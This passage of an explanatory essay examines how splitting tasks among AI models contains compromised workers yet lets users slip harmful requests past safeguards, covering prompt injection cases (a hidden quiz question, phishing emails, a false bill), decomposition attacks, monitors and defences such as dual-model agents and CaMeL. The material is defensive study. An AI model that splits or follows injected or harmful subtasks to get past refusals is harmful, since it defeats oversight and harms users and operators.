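# Splitting tasks between AI models as a means of containment and a route past misuse safeguards

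## What it means to split a task, and who sees the whole

Developers mostly split work between AI models for speed and quality, but the split also determines how much of the job each model knows about. A model that has only one part can leak or damage little if an attacker takes it over, but it also has little information to help it recognize when the person handing out the parts means harm.

Suppose an office manager plans a surprise retirement party for a colleague. She orders a cake from a baker, books a room at a restaurant and asks a friend in the records department to find old photographs. This is *decomposition*, dividing a task into subtasks whose results someone later combines. The office manager is the *coordinator*, the person or program that divides the task, hands out the subtasks and combines the results. The baker, the restaurant and the friend are *workers*. In AI systems,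 a worker is a model or one session of a model. Two sessions of the same model count as two workers because neither has access to the other's conversation.

Each worker's *view* is the part of the task and its data that the worker can see. The baker sees a name to write in icing and a collection time, while the restaurant sees a date and a headcount. A *compartment* is a worker plus the limited data, tools and permissions it gets. For example, the friend has a key to the photo archive but no access to the party budget. If the baker gossips, the colleague may find out about a cake, but not about the restaurant or the guests. But if the colleague hates surprises, the baker can't object to the plan, because the baker doesn't know that a surprise is planned.

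In AI systems the coordinator is often a model too. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the AI company Anthropic's definition of an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop, on its own. A lead agent takes a user's question, plans, breaks the question into subtasks and starts a separate session for each one. Each session works in its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and sends back a summary of its findings, and the lead agent assembles the answer. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), a guide for companies, calls such workers "subagents", each with its own context window, tools and instructions.

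Security is rarely the main reason for such a design. The guide recommends subagents when one agent's context grows so crowded that its performance drops, when tasks can run in parallel, or when a single agent struggles to pick the right tool. It says subagents also make permissions modular, but reports that a single agent with well-organised instructions frequently beat them on quality, often at lower cost. So a worker's narrow view of the task is often a side effect of other engineering goals, and an engineer who merges two slow subagents may widen that view without considering security.

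Agents that each do one part of a task may still know about the whole. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One lead agent split the problem and assigned the parts to 999 helpers. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off virtual machine with no internet access, which restricted what it could do to the outside world. But the agents had the full list of 60 statements to prove, including the final theorem, and a shared database where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. The sandboxes therefore did little to limit what a helper could know about the project.

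### Compromise and misuse

Whether a narrow view helps or hurts depends on who is hostile. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, sorts risks partly on this basis, because defences against bad people differ a great deal from defences against bad AI systems. In misuse, the user is the adversary and instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system is the adversary and knowingly does what its developer did not intend.

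For split tasks, it is useful to distinguish misuse from *compromise*. A worker is compromised when an outsider's control, or a fault in the worker itself, makes it act against its operator. Compromise is broader than misalignment because it includes a well-meaning model that someone else has hijacked. When a worker is compromised, the coordinator is honest but the worker is not, so limiting what the worker knows helps protect the operator. In misuse, the hostile party is the user, who coordinates honest models that would decline if they understood what they were contributing to, so their ignorance helps the user. A *decomposition attack* is misuse of this sort, in which a harmful task arrives as requests that are each acceptable alone.

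Real cases can mix the two. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it. An attacker can also take over a coordinator, and then the attacker has the widest view in the system and the compartments below the coordinator offer much less protection.

A worker model can be compromised even when its own aims are sound. The most common way is *prompt injection*, in which a model reads material containing a hidden instruction and obeys it as if its user had given it. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, attributes this weakness to the form of a model's input, which is a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Nothing in that sequence separates the developer's instructions from, say, a web page the model is supposed to summarise.

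*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) gives a harmless demonstration. Howard asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, for worked answers to an algebra quiz with five questions on the printed page. In one version of the file, Howard had deliberately hidden a sixth question, which was invisible on the page but available to any software that extracted the text. Both assistants noticed something peculiar about the document but still solved the sixth problem. Their algebra was correct, but the hidden text had changed the assignment.

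Criminals exploit the same weakness. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions, written to manipulate both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Success rates for prompt injection have declined over time, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Rijo nonetheless holds that no fix exists. Both claims can be true, because training can make a model less likely to follow odd instructions while its input remains a single run of text.

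### What each safeguard sees

Developers layer measures against misuse, called *safeguards*, in the hope that one will cover the gaps in another. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a summary of the *International AI Safety Report* for security staff, lists the usual layers as training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and tracking after release. These layers differ in how much of a task they can examine.

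Trained refusal is part of the model, so it can draw only on the information the model is given, which is normally the current conversation and any documents or stored notes the operator has attached. A model asked for one subtask in a fresh session decides whether to refuse based on that subtask alone.

A filter is usually a classifier, a separate and smaller AI system that scores a request or an answer. Anthropic attached classifiers to its model Claude Fable 5 to detect potential misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* explains that when a classifier triggers, a different model answers instead, the user is told, and the rest of that chat stays with the other model. Anthropic tuned these classifiers conservatively and concedes that they sometimes catch harmless requests. The share of harmless requests, conversations or users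 that a safeguard flags is its *false-positive rate*, which limits how strict any safeguard can be. A filter typically examines one message, perhaps with the conversation around it.

Monitors vary the most in how much they see. Shah and colleagues list several ways to build one: classifiers that output a probability of harm, readings of the model's internal activations, and people who audit content by hand. A monitor can work after the model has answered, so it can in principle read weeks of records from many conversations. In practice, what it sees depends on which records the operator keeps and whether they can be linked. For the Fermat team, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and an offline monitor reviewed all of the team's actions. Even monitors that cover every action may judge each one separately. *Aggregate monitoring* instead judges many requests together,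 across a conversation, an account or several accounts.

Developers can also restrict who gets access, which makes the content of a request matter less. Fable and a second model, Mythos, are the same underlying system. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Shah and colleagues also suggest restrictions for users who often trigger safety monitors. This links separate requests from one user, but only those that looked suspicious on their own.

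### The Manhattan Project

People encountered both effects long before language models existed. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, according to *The Bomb Goes Public*. Its military head, General Leslie Groves, made compartmentalization the basis of its security. According to the official history, the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, people could receive classified information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much as the job required. The regulations also put employees into small teams, each on its own phase of the work, and barred them from inspecting or discussing anyone else's. Managers broke up plant blueprints before distributing them so that no single reader would learn much about the overall project.

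Some information still had to pass between compartments, and Groves restricted it tightly. In June 1943 he and two scientific leaders, Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, agreed that the Chicago laboratory and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos could share only data that would benefit work at both places. The agreement named the people who could exchange it and limited them to formal reports, secret letters or visits. The most sensitive matters could be discussed only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader visited Chicago.

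Very few people knew the purpose of the Manhattan Project. In *Loose Talk*, a review of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book, Shapin (2021) reports Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1 per cent of employees knew before Hiroshima that the goal was an atomic weapon, which would be some 1,300 people on the peak payroll. Many of the rest learned what they had been working on from radio news of the bombing, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a general history of the programme. At one uranium plant, officials gave employees a plausible but false account of the process and the product. Harry Truman did not know the project's purpose while he was vice-president. Only Groves knew the entire project, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014).

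Compartmentalisation did not stop leaks from the wartime atomic bomb project. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) quotes a declassified internal history that counts over 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 suspected cases of espionage. The National Counterintelligence Center attributed most of the leaks to carelessness or ignorance. We can't tell from these figures how much worse each leak would have been if the people who talked had known more, and there is no uncompartmented bomb project to compare.

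The worst losses came from Los Alamos, where Groves had given most ground on secrecy. Two scientists there, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed weapon design information to the Soviet Union, each without knowing about the other. Oppenheimer had insisted that scientists at the laboratory talk freely, and the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* recounts that they held a weekly colloquium on its technical problems. Groves complained about the colloquium, then settled for excluding technicians. After Fuchs's arrest in 1950, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission remarked that the spy had been "in the middle" of things and not on the edge. Nobody had noticed at the time. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a page of the 1944 internal history, written in the belief that no substantial information had got out. Compartments limited what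 a spy at the edge could give away but did little about a spy at the centre.

The other effect was on the workers' judgement. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard circulated a petition against using the bomb on Japan before the country had heard the surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. Between 65 and 150 people signed one draft or another. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) points out that only a small group at any given site knew enough about their own jobs to consider signing. Military authorities also halted the petition at Oak Ridge, Oppenheimer talked a colleague out of circulating it at Los Alamos, and Groves held on to it until August. Those were deliberate acts against people who already had an opinion. Compartments kept thousands of others from forming one, because they did not know that they were making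 a bomb. Groves had designed the rule to stop spies, and the museum regards this effect on the workers as inadvertent.

Scientists complained loudly that the rule also slowed the work. Szilard told a committee of Congress that compartmentalization had kept the project from realising it could produce enough light uranium for bombs, because the facts it needed to combine were in different compartments. "We could have had it eighteen months earlier," he said. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month and compared the policy to working with "three hands tied behind your back". Groves, by contrast, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and thought it made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs.

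Groves was defending his own system, and Szilard had spent the war under surveillance on Groves's orders, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, so Szilard's eighteen months is best read as an aggrieved participant's estimate. James Franck, another physicist on the project, is more persuasive because he conceded something to each side. He said in September 1945 that the Army had to be unrelenting about secrecy, and that this had wasted a great deal of talent and time. Groves's own concession supports both of Franck's points. He let scientists see more than his rule allowed at the laboratory that had to turn everyone's results into a weapon, and Fuchs and Hall spied there.

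Anyone who splits a task between AI models, or who has to guard a model against users who split tasks themselves, faces the same question of who the split prevents from seeing the whole task and who can still see it.

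## The argument that splitting work limits damage

Suppose a letting agency uses an AI agent with access to the records of all five of its branches to answer tenants' emails. An attacker who took over the agent, for example by hiding an instruction in an attachment, could reach all of those records. If the agency instead used five agents, each with access to one branch's records, an attacker who took over one of them could reach only that branch's records.

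The argument is simple and mostly sound, but it rests on five premises:

1. The task divides into parts that need little context. Otherwise the workers do poor work, or the operator keeps widening their views until the compartments mean little.
2. The boundaries hold, so a worker can't reach data or tools outside its compartment.
3. Compartments fail independently, so whatever compromises one worker doesn't compromise the rest.
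4. The coordinator can be trusted, since it deals with every compartment.
5. Someone checks the results when combining them, so that a compromised worker can't do its damage through the answer it hands back.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder set out the core of this argument in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of their eight design principles for shared computers is *least privilege*, which means giving each program or user only the privileges that the job requires. This "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error" and makes misuse of a privilege easier to investigate, because fewer programs could be responsible. They cite as an example the military's need-to-know rule, which Groves applied to the bomb project.

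At an airline, for example, a reservation agent can make or cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent can also print the passenger lists for certain flights. The airline may not want reservation agents to print these lists, so that police requests for them go to the right level of management. This rule makes sense even if nobody suspects the reservation agents of anything.

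Saltzer and Schroeder offered design principles because no one knew how to build a system without flaws. One of them, least privilege, is therefore meant to limit the damage when another defence fails. Giving a reservation agent only the access the job requires doesn't make the agent harder to bribe, but it limits what someone can get by bribing them.

### Five data stores

To calculate what the letting agency gains, assume that its five branches' data stores are equally valuable and that each agent has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised in a year.

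With one agent, the agency has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing all five stores, an average loss of 0.1 stores a year. With five workers, each has a 2 per cent chance of losing one store, so the average is still 0.1. The chance that all five workers get through the year safely is 0.98⁵, or 90.4 per cent, so the chance of losing at least one store rises to 9.6 per cent. The chance of losing all five falls to 0.02⁵, about 3 in a billion.

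| Arrangement | Average stores lost | Chance of losing any | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.1 | 2% | 2% |
| Five independent workers | 0.1 | 9.6% | about 3 in a billion |
| Five workers with one shared flaw | 0.1 | 2% | 2% |
| Five independent workers, plus a coordinator that can open every store | 0.2 | 11.4% | 2% |

The agency therefore has small losses more often instead of a rare large one. Whether that is better depends on how harm grows with the size of the loss. If every incident costs the same to investigate and report, the agency is nearly five times worse off. If stolen records do more harm in combination, so that harm grows with the square of the number of stores lost, the expected harm falls by almost four-fifths.

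The 2 per cent figure may overstate each worker's risk, because a worker that reads only one branch's email meets fewer hostile messages than an agent that reads everyone's. If the risk were proportional to the amount of email read, each worker's chance of compromise would be about 0.4 per cent, and the average loss would be a fifth of what it is at 2 per cent. An attacker can undo that advantage by sending the same message to all five branches.

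If all five workers share one flaw, such as a weakness to the same hidden instruction, then whatever takes over one takes over all of them, and the chance of losing everything returns to 2 per cent. Even if only a tenth of each worker's 2 per cent risk comes from a common flaw, the chance of losing everything is about 1 in 500, more than half a million times the figure for fully independent workers.

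### Parts that need little context

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle provides the clearest demonstration that a long task can be split into very small steps. A player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move to a separate worker, which received the rules, the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, then chose the next move and passed on the new position. The system solved the puzzle without a mistake, using a small, cheap model.

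Few jobs are this easy to divide. The position of the disks shows everything a worker needs to know about earlier moves, and the researchers supplied the strategy themselves. They leave open which important problems are hard to divide this way. OpenAI's *iterated amplification* is a training method for tasks too complicated for a person to do or judge whole, such as designing a transit system. It similarly assumes that a person can look at a piece of the task and identify clear smaller components, and it works only if that is true.

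Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found that the effect of splitting work depends heavily on the task. They compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team and test, using matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, where workers could search different sources at once, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning test set in Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent. To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and made the wall. A team assigned one worker to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall, although the first two jobs didn't need separate workers because the information was instantly available.

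Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of a test's tasks. The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger. Operators therefore probably have less and less to gain in performance from splitting medium-sized jobs, and would have to justify doing so on security grounds alone. Splitting still improves performance on very large jobs, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by 1,000 agents.

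### Boundaries between compartments

A compartment reliably limits what a component can reveal. "A component cannot transfer information that it does not have," the engineer Eric Drexler writes in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report on advanced AI. This holds however the components encode their messages to each other, but only if the information is missing from the system's training as well as its inputs. Language models have trained on much of the public internet, so the agency can withhold a branch's records from a worker but not general knowledge, which the worker can often use to guess what its part of the job is for.

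Information usually leaks between compartments through whatever they share. Another of the 1975 principles, least common mechanism, is to minimise the machinery that several users depend on, because every shared mechanism is a possible path for information between them. For AI workers, the shared mechanism could be a common memory, a log or a task list. The Fermat team's shared database was useful because it let information move between sandboxes.

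Permissions are also harder to check when they can be changed. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that to find out whether a user called O'Hara can read a file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who can change it, and so on. The same questions apply to a worker that can ask its coordinator for more tools.

Saltzer and Schroeder define complete isolation as a state in which no information or control flows between compartments, but a coordinator has to receive the workers' results to combine them. A compromised worker's report could contain a prompt injection that compromises the coordinator. It is therefore easier to restrict a worker's access to data and tools than to restrict its influence on other models.

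### Independent failures

Most of the evidence on whether AI models fail together concerns ordinary mistakes rather than attacks, so it is only an indirect guide to whether one attack would work on several models. It still gives reason to doubt that models from different suppliers will fail independently.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and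 had different architectures.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any claim of excessive agreement depends on what the researcher thinks independence would look like and on the choice of models and questions.

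Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, addressed part of this problem by correcting for how tempting each wrong answer was to other models. They also looked for a kind of difference between models that does reduce shared failure. Their measure uses file compression. If two models' writing compresses well together, the models probably share patterns in how they produce text. Across 38 models and ten sets of test questions, pairs that differed more on this measure failed together less often. The relationship was modest, and agreement beyond chance was still about half as large among the most different pairs as among the most similar. Differences in the meaning of what the models wrote predicted almost nothing about shared failure.

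Operators can probably gain some independence by choosing models that really differ, but using a different company's model in each compartment guarantees little. Running five copies of one model is cheaper and riskier. Random testing can make the copies' errors look more independent than they are. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the same model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, however, a few moves caused repeated errors for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. An attacker looks for inputs like these, which random tests will seldom include.

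### The coordinator and the checks

Saltzer and Schroeder describe a computer that keeps programs apart by limiting each one to a certain range of memory. A supervisor program maintains the list of ranges, and if it makes a mistake, one program can end up with another's memory, so the isolation depends on the supervisor working correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder advised keeping protection mechanisms small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line. Nobody can inspect a language model that way, which is a good reason not to let a coordinating model decide its workers' permissions.

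In the last row of the table, the agency adds a coordinator that can open every store and has its own 2 per cent chance of compromise. The chance of losing everything goes back to 2 per cent and the average loss nearly doubles, so the agency would have done better with one agent. A coordinator should therefore have less access than its position might suggest, and it can often assign work without being able to open the records.

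For actions that need wide access, Saltzer and Schroeder recommend separation of privilege, in which different people or programs hold the two keys needed to open a lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open one. The letting agency could require a branch manager's approval before any program exports that branch's records.

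Checking matters because even a well-contained worker returns an answer. Kim, Gu and colleagues compared teams that combined their agents' outputs without review to teams in which a coordinator reviewed the outputs first. Errors grew an estimated 17.2-fold without review and 4.4-fold with it, based on records of the agents' work. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

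Voting is a stronger check, at least against random mistakes. In the Hanoi experiment, workers voted on each move until one answer led by *k* votes. If each vote is correct with probability *p*, errors are independent and there is only one rival answer, the correct move wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

and the chance of a flawless run is that number raised to the power of the number of moves. A worker that is right 99 per cent of the time will, on average, make a mistake within about 100 moves. With a lead of three votes it has roughly a 34 per cent chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves perfectly, and with a lead of four the chance is about 99 per cent. The model in the experiment was more accurate than this and needed a lead of only three.

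An attacker who plants a false figure in a document that every voter reads can defeat voting, however large a lead it requires, because the voters will agree on the false figure. A separate checking model may also miss the error. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because it marked their wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake. A good checker has to differ from the workers and know enough about the whole job to recognise a bad result. That knowledge gives it a wider view than any worker has, which makes it a more attractive target.

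### Security amplification

Least privilege reduces what an attacker gains from a compromised worker. In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed that splitting tasks could also make a worker harder to compromise.

Christiano measures a system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly. *Security amplification* means combining many copies of a system into a slower group that is much harder to attack. Developers would then train a fast model to imitate the group, build a new group from copies of that model, and repeat. For this to produce very secure systems, each round must multiply the difficulty of an attack.

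Christiano calls his method for building the group *meta-execution*. When a message arrives, no worker reads all of it. One worker receives a description such as "a sentence made of the words in this list", where each item in the list stands for another worker that has seen that word and can answer questions about it. The first worker asks for the information it needs. Other workers split its questions further where they can and send back answers in the same indirect form. Eventually the group assembles a reply.

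Christiano's example is a worker that, for some unknown reason, fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". An attacker with direct access would send the phrase. In the group, the three words go to different workers, and after that each worker mostly sees text that other workers wrote. The attacker now has to get some worker to write the whole phrase itself, and the workers can vary their wording at random to make this unlikely.

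The general version of the argument depends on complexity. Suppose that even the simplest attack on a worker is more complex than any question that can't be split further. The group can then break every incoming question into pieces too simple to contain an attack, so corrupting the group takes a more complex attack than corrupting a single worker.

Christiano tentatively measures a question's complexity by how unlikely a well-meaning person would be to produce it when choosing questions at random. On this measure, a part is reliably simpler than the whole only if the whole is hard to guess from the part. If a worker splits a question into 16 parts, the chance of guessing the original from any one part should be at most about 1 in 32. So a worker that sees only one part is safer because it can't tell what the larger question was, and the same ignorance helps a user in a decomposition attack.

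Christiano thought the biggest uncertainty was whether meta-execution could work at all, and he expected that even if it did, people would struggle to tell whether it had improved security. He later added that it clearly couldn't work on its own. Some skills also can't be divided into smaller tasks. People who translate well often can't explain how they do it, and a group in which nobody sees the whole sentence will translate worse. If the work is split finely enough, the group may only be able to look words up in a dictionary. Christiano was willing to lose some abilities this way, provided that the group could still learn to use outside expertise.

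He also worried that a bad argument might remain convincing however the group broke it down, so further splitting would never expose it. He observed that ten copies of a person shown the same corrupting argument will all misbehave, so adding copies wouldn't help. And because each copy sees only a small piece, an attack spread across many pieces may be harder for the group to notice than for one careful reader.

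### Bounded services

Drexler applied the idea of limited parts to advanced AI as a whole. He argued that developers could provide a growing collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a machine part. One service would develop new ones. Many writers on AI risk had assumed that very capable AI would instead be a single agent with goals of its own. Drexler's collection could eventually do whatever a general agent could do, though no single service would need every ability.

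Developers can limit what a service does without understanding how it works inside. They can restrict the information it receives, the size of the model, what it retains between tasks and the range of tasks in its training. Drexler also expected pressure for efficiency to help, because unneeded abilities use resources and developers trying to optimise a system should remove them. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path.

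Language model developers have instead mostly trained general models and put them to many uses, so the same model may translate a letter, plan a route and write software. A model given one small part of a task is therefore usually very capable, even though it sees little of the whole. Drexler's proposal still partly applies, because he accepted that a service could have broad knowledge of the world and still do a narrow task. But the limits then have to come from restrictions on the model's data, tools and permissions, and if those restrictions fail, an attacker gets a general-purpose system.

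Meyerson and colleagues make a similar safety case for splitting work into very small steps. They argue that strictly limiting what each worker sees would allow better sandboxing and auditing, make it harder for workers to collude, and let operators rely on small models that are less dangerous in themselves. Their experiment supports the claim about reliability, but it included no attacker, so it did not test the claim about safety.

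Drexler listed several risks that bounded services would not remove. Bad actors could use the services, and interacting services might together start to behave like an agent that nobody intended to build. An inspector who examined each service separately could miss either problem. Drexler also saw no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents.

### Good parts and bad wholes

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argues against the hope that a group of well-behaved workers will itself behave well. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that the room produces sensible Chinese. Searle used it to argue that the room as a whole doesn't understand Chinese. Yudkowsky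 thinks the room can understand Chinese even though the person inside doesn't, and concludes that the person's values have no influence on what the room says.

Christiano described a large group of workers who each live for one day and pass messages to one another, without any of them knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He argues that an agent's good intentions apply to things the agent understands, so the workers' good intentions can't guide the work if only the group understands its purpose. He imagines workers who can learn algebra in a day but collectively use an advanced technique for training neural networks. They could be honest, kind and free to depart from their instructions, and still not know whether the group was using the technique for good or evil.

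Christiano replied that he had never relied on the claim that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thought a system goes wrong because of particular internal pressures towards bad outcomes. He wanted to start with weak agents that lack those pressures, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing the pressures, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could together carry out a harmful process, and that his plan would fail if they did. The two men disagreed mainly about how far difficult thinking can be broken into parts, which Christiano wanted to settle by experiment.

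Yudkowsky's objection does little to weaken the case for least privilege. The letting agency needs a compromised worker to have access to only one branch's records, and that limit holds whether or not the worker understands the business. The five workers don't need to be wise as a group. The objection is much more serious for an operator who also expects the workers to recognise a harmful job and refuse it.

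## How AI agents are divided into compartments

Each of the letting agency's five agents has one branch's records, but it still reads email from strangers and then acts. Separating the branches doesn't change this, so designers also split each agent into one part that reads untrusted text and another that has the power to act.

### A model that acts and a model that reads

Suppose a branch manager asks the agent to find a plumber's address in a tenant's email and send the plumber the agency's repair form. An ordinary agent would open the email, find the address and send the form in one session. If the email contained a prompt injection, the model would read it while it had access to tools for sending messages and opening records.

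In 2023 Willison proposed using two models instead, a design known as the *dual-model* or dual-LLM pattern. The *privileged model* takes the manager's request, plans the work and uses the tools, but never reads the tenant's email. The *quarantined model* reads the email but has no tools. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe how an ordinary program can pass values between the two. For the plumber, the steps would be:

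1. The privileged model tells the program to fetch the email. The program stores the text without showing it to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the plumber's address. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address, which the program stores under the name ADDRESS.
3. The privileged model tells the program to send the repair form to ADDRESS. The program fills in the real address as it sends the form.

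A hidden instruction to forward the branch's tenancy records would now reach only the quarantined model, which can't open records or send anything. That model can still give a wrong answer, and if the email tricks it into returning a stranger's address, the repair form goes to the stranger. The pattern protects the choice and order of the agent's actions, which security researchers call *control-flow integrity*, but not the data those actions use.

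The privileged model is the coordinator. It handles the quarantined model's reports without reading them, so a prompt injection in those reports can't reach it.

### Simpler patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected six such patterns, all based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern gives up some flexibility.

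The action selector is the most restrictive design. A customer-service model built this way translates each request into an item on a fixed list, such as sending a link to the customer's last order or pointing to the password settings. The model never sees the result, so nothing in the result can mislead it, but it also can't answer questions about the result.

*Plan-then-execute* lets the model see the results of its actions but not change its plan in response. If a user asks for today's schedule to be sent to their boss, John Doe, the model first commits to two actions, reading the calendar and emailing John Doe. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add an action or change the recipient, but it can still alter the body of the email, which depends on the calendar's contents.

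In *map-reduce*, a separate worker reads each document and a later step combines the answers. For example, if an agent has to send this month's invoices to the accounts department, one worker per file answers yes or no to whether that file is an invoice. A malicious file can cause its worker to count it as an invoice, but it can't affect how other workers treat other files, and its author could have achieved the same result by planting a real invoice. The answers need to be in a form that can't carry an instruction, such as a number or a yes or no. The protection also disappears if the model that writes the final email opens the files itself.

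Plan-then-execute and map-reduce both assume that the user's own request is honest. *Context minimization* handles some cases where it isn't. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and includes text meant to win a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database search for current offers, and the system deletes the customer's wording before the model replies. The extra text can't influence the reply, though the model still read it when choosing the search.

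### CaMeL's labels

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is meant to stop the repair form from going to a stranger, which none of these patterns would do. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress towards a robust solution" in two and a half years and thought this paper finally broke the trend.

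CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter that runs the program attaches a label to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that the label records where the value came from (its *sources*) and who may read it (its *readers*). A value computed from other values takes on their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tool, the values it would receive and their labels against the operator's policies, and allows or refuses the call.

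The source of the plumber's address is a tenant's email. The agency could allow messages only to addresses in its own contact list. This would keep the form from going to a stranger, but it would also block the manager's legitimate request. A looser policy could check who is allowed to read the data being sent. Anyone may read a blank repair form, so it can go to any address, while only branch staff may read tenants' bank details, so the interpreter would refuse to send those to an address taken from an email. The manager's request would then go through, but a blank form might occasionally go to the wrong person.

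### What the labels gain and cost

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) retested CaMeL with two models, running each of the 16 banking tasks three times per model. Without policy checks or attacks, CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs with one model and 34 with the other. With policy checks on, it completed 18 with each model.

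CaMeL's policy checks improved security only slightly, because few attacks succeeded without them. Attackers succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs under attack without the checks, and in none of 588 with them. In about two-thirds of the pairs of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the plan would never include, so separating the two models was enough to stop the attack. Testing against a fixed set of attacks probably understates how much the labels would help against someone who studies the system and targets the data. Even so, an operator with low stakes could reasonably run CaMeL without the checks.

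Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, which lets the privileged model *endorse* certain outside data, marking it as acceptable for a sensitive action, before the agent has read any of it. With the better two of three models, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs, and across all three it resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs. Both failures came from one task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker has swapped the file for a false bill. Blocking every payment based on a file would have stopped the attack, but it would also have stopped the agent from paying a genuine bill. The label correctly shows that the bill came from a file, but the agent would need some other way to tell that the bill is false.

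CaMeL's designers met the same problem. Garby and colleagues recount that the original evaluation recorded two successful injections. One was this kind of payment, which the designers had excluded from the threats CaMeL covers. The other was a false positive, because the benchmark counted an accurate quotation from hotel reviews as a successful attack.

### Several divided agents together

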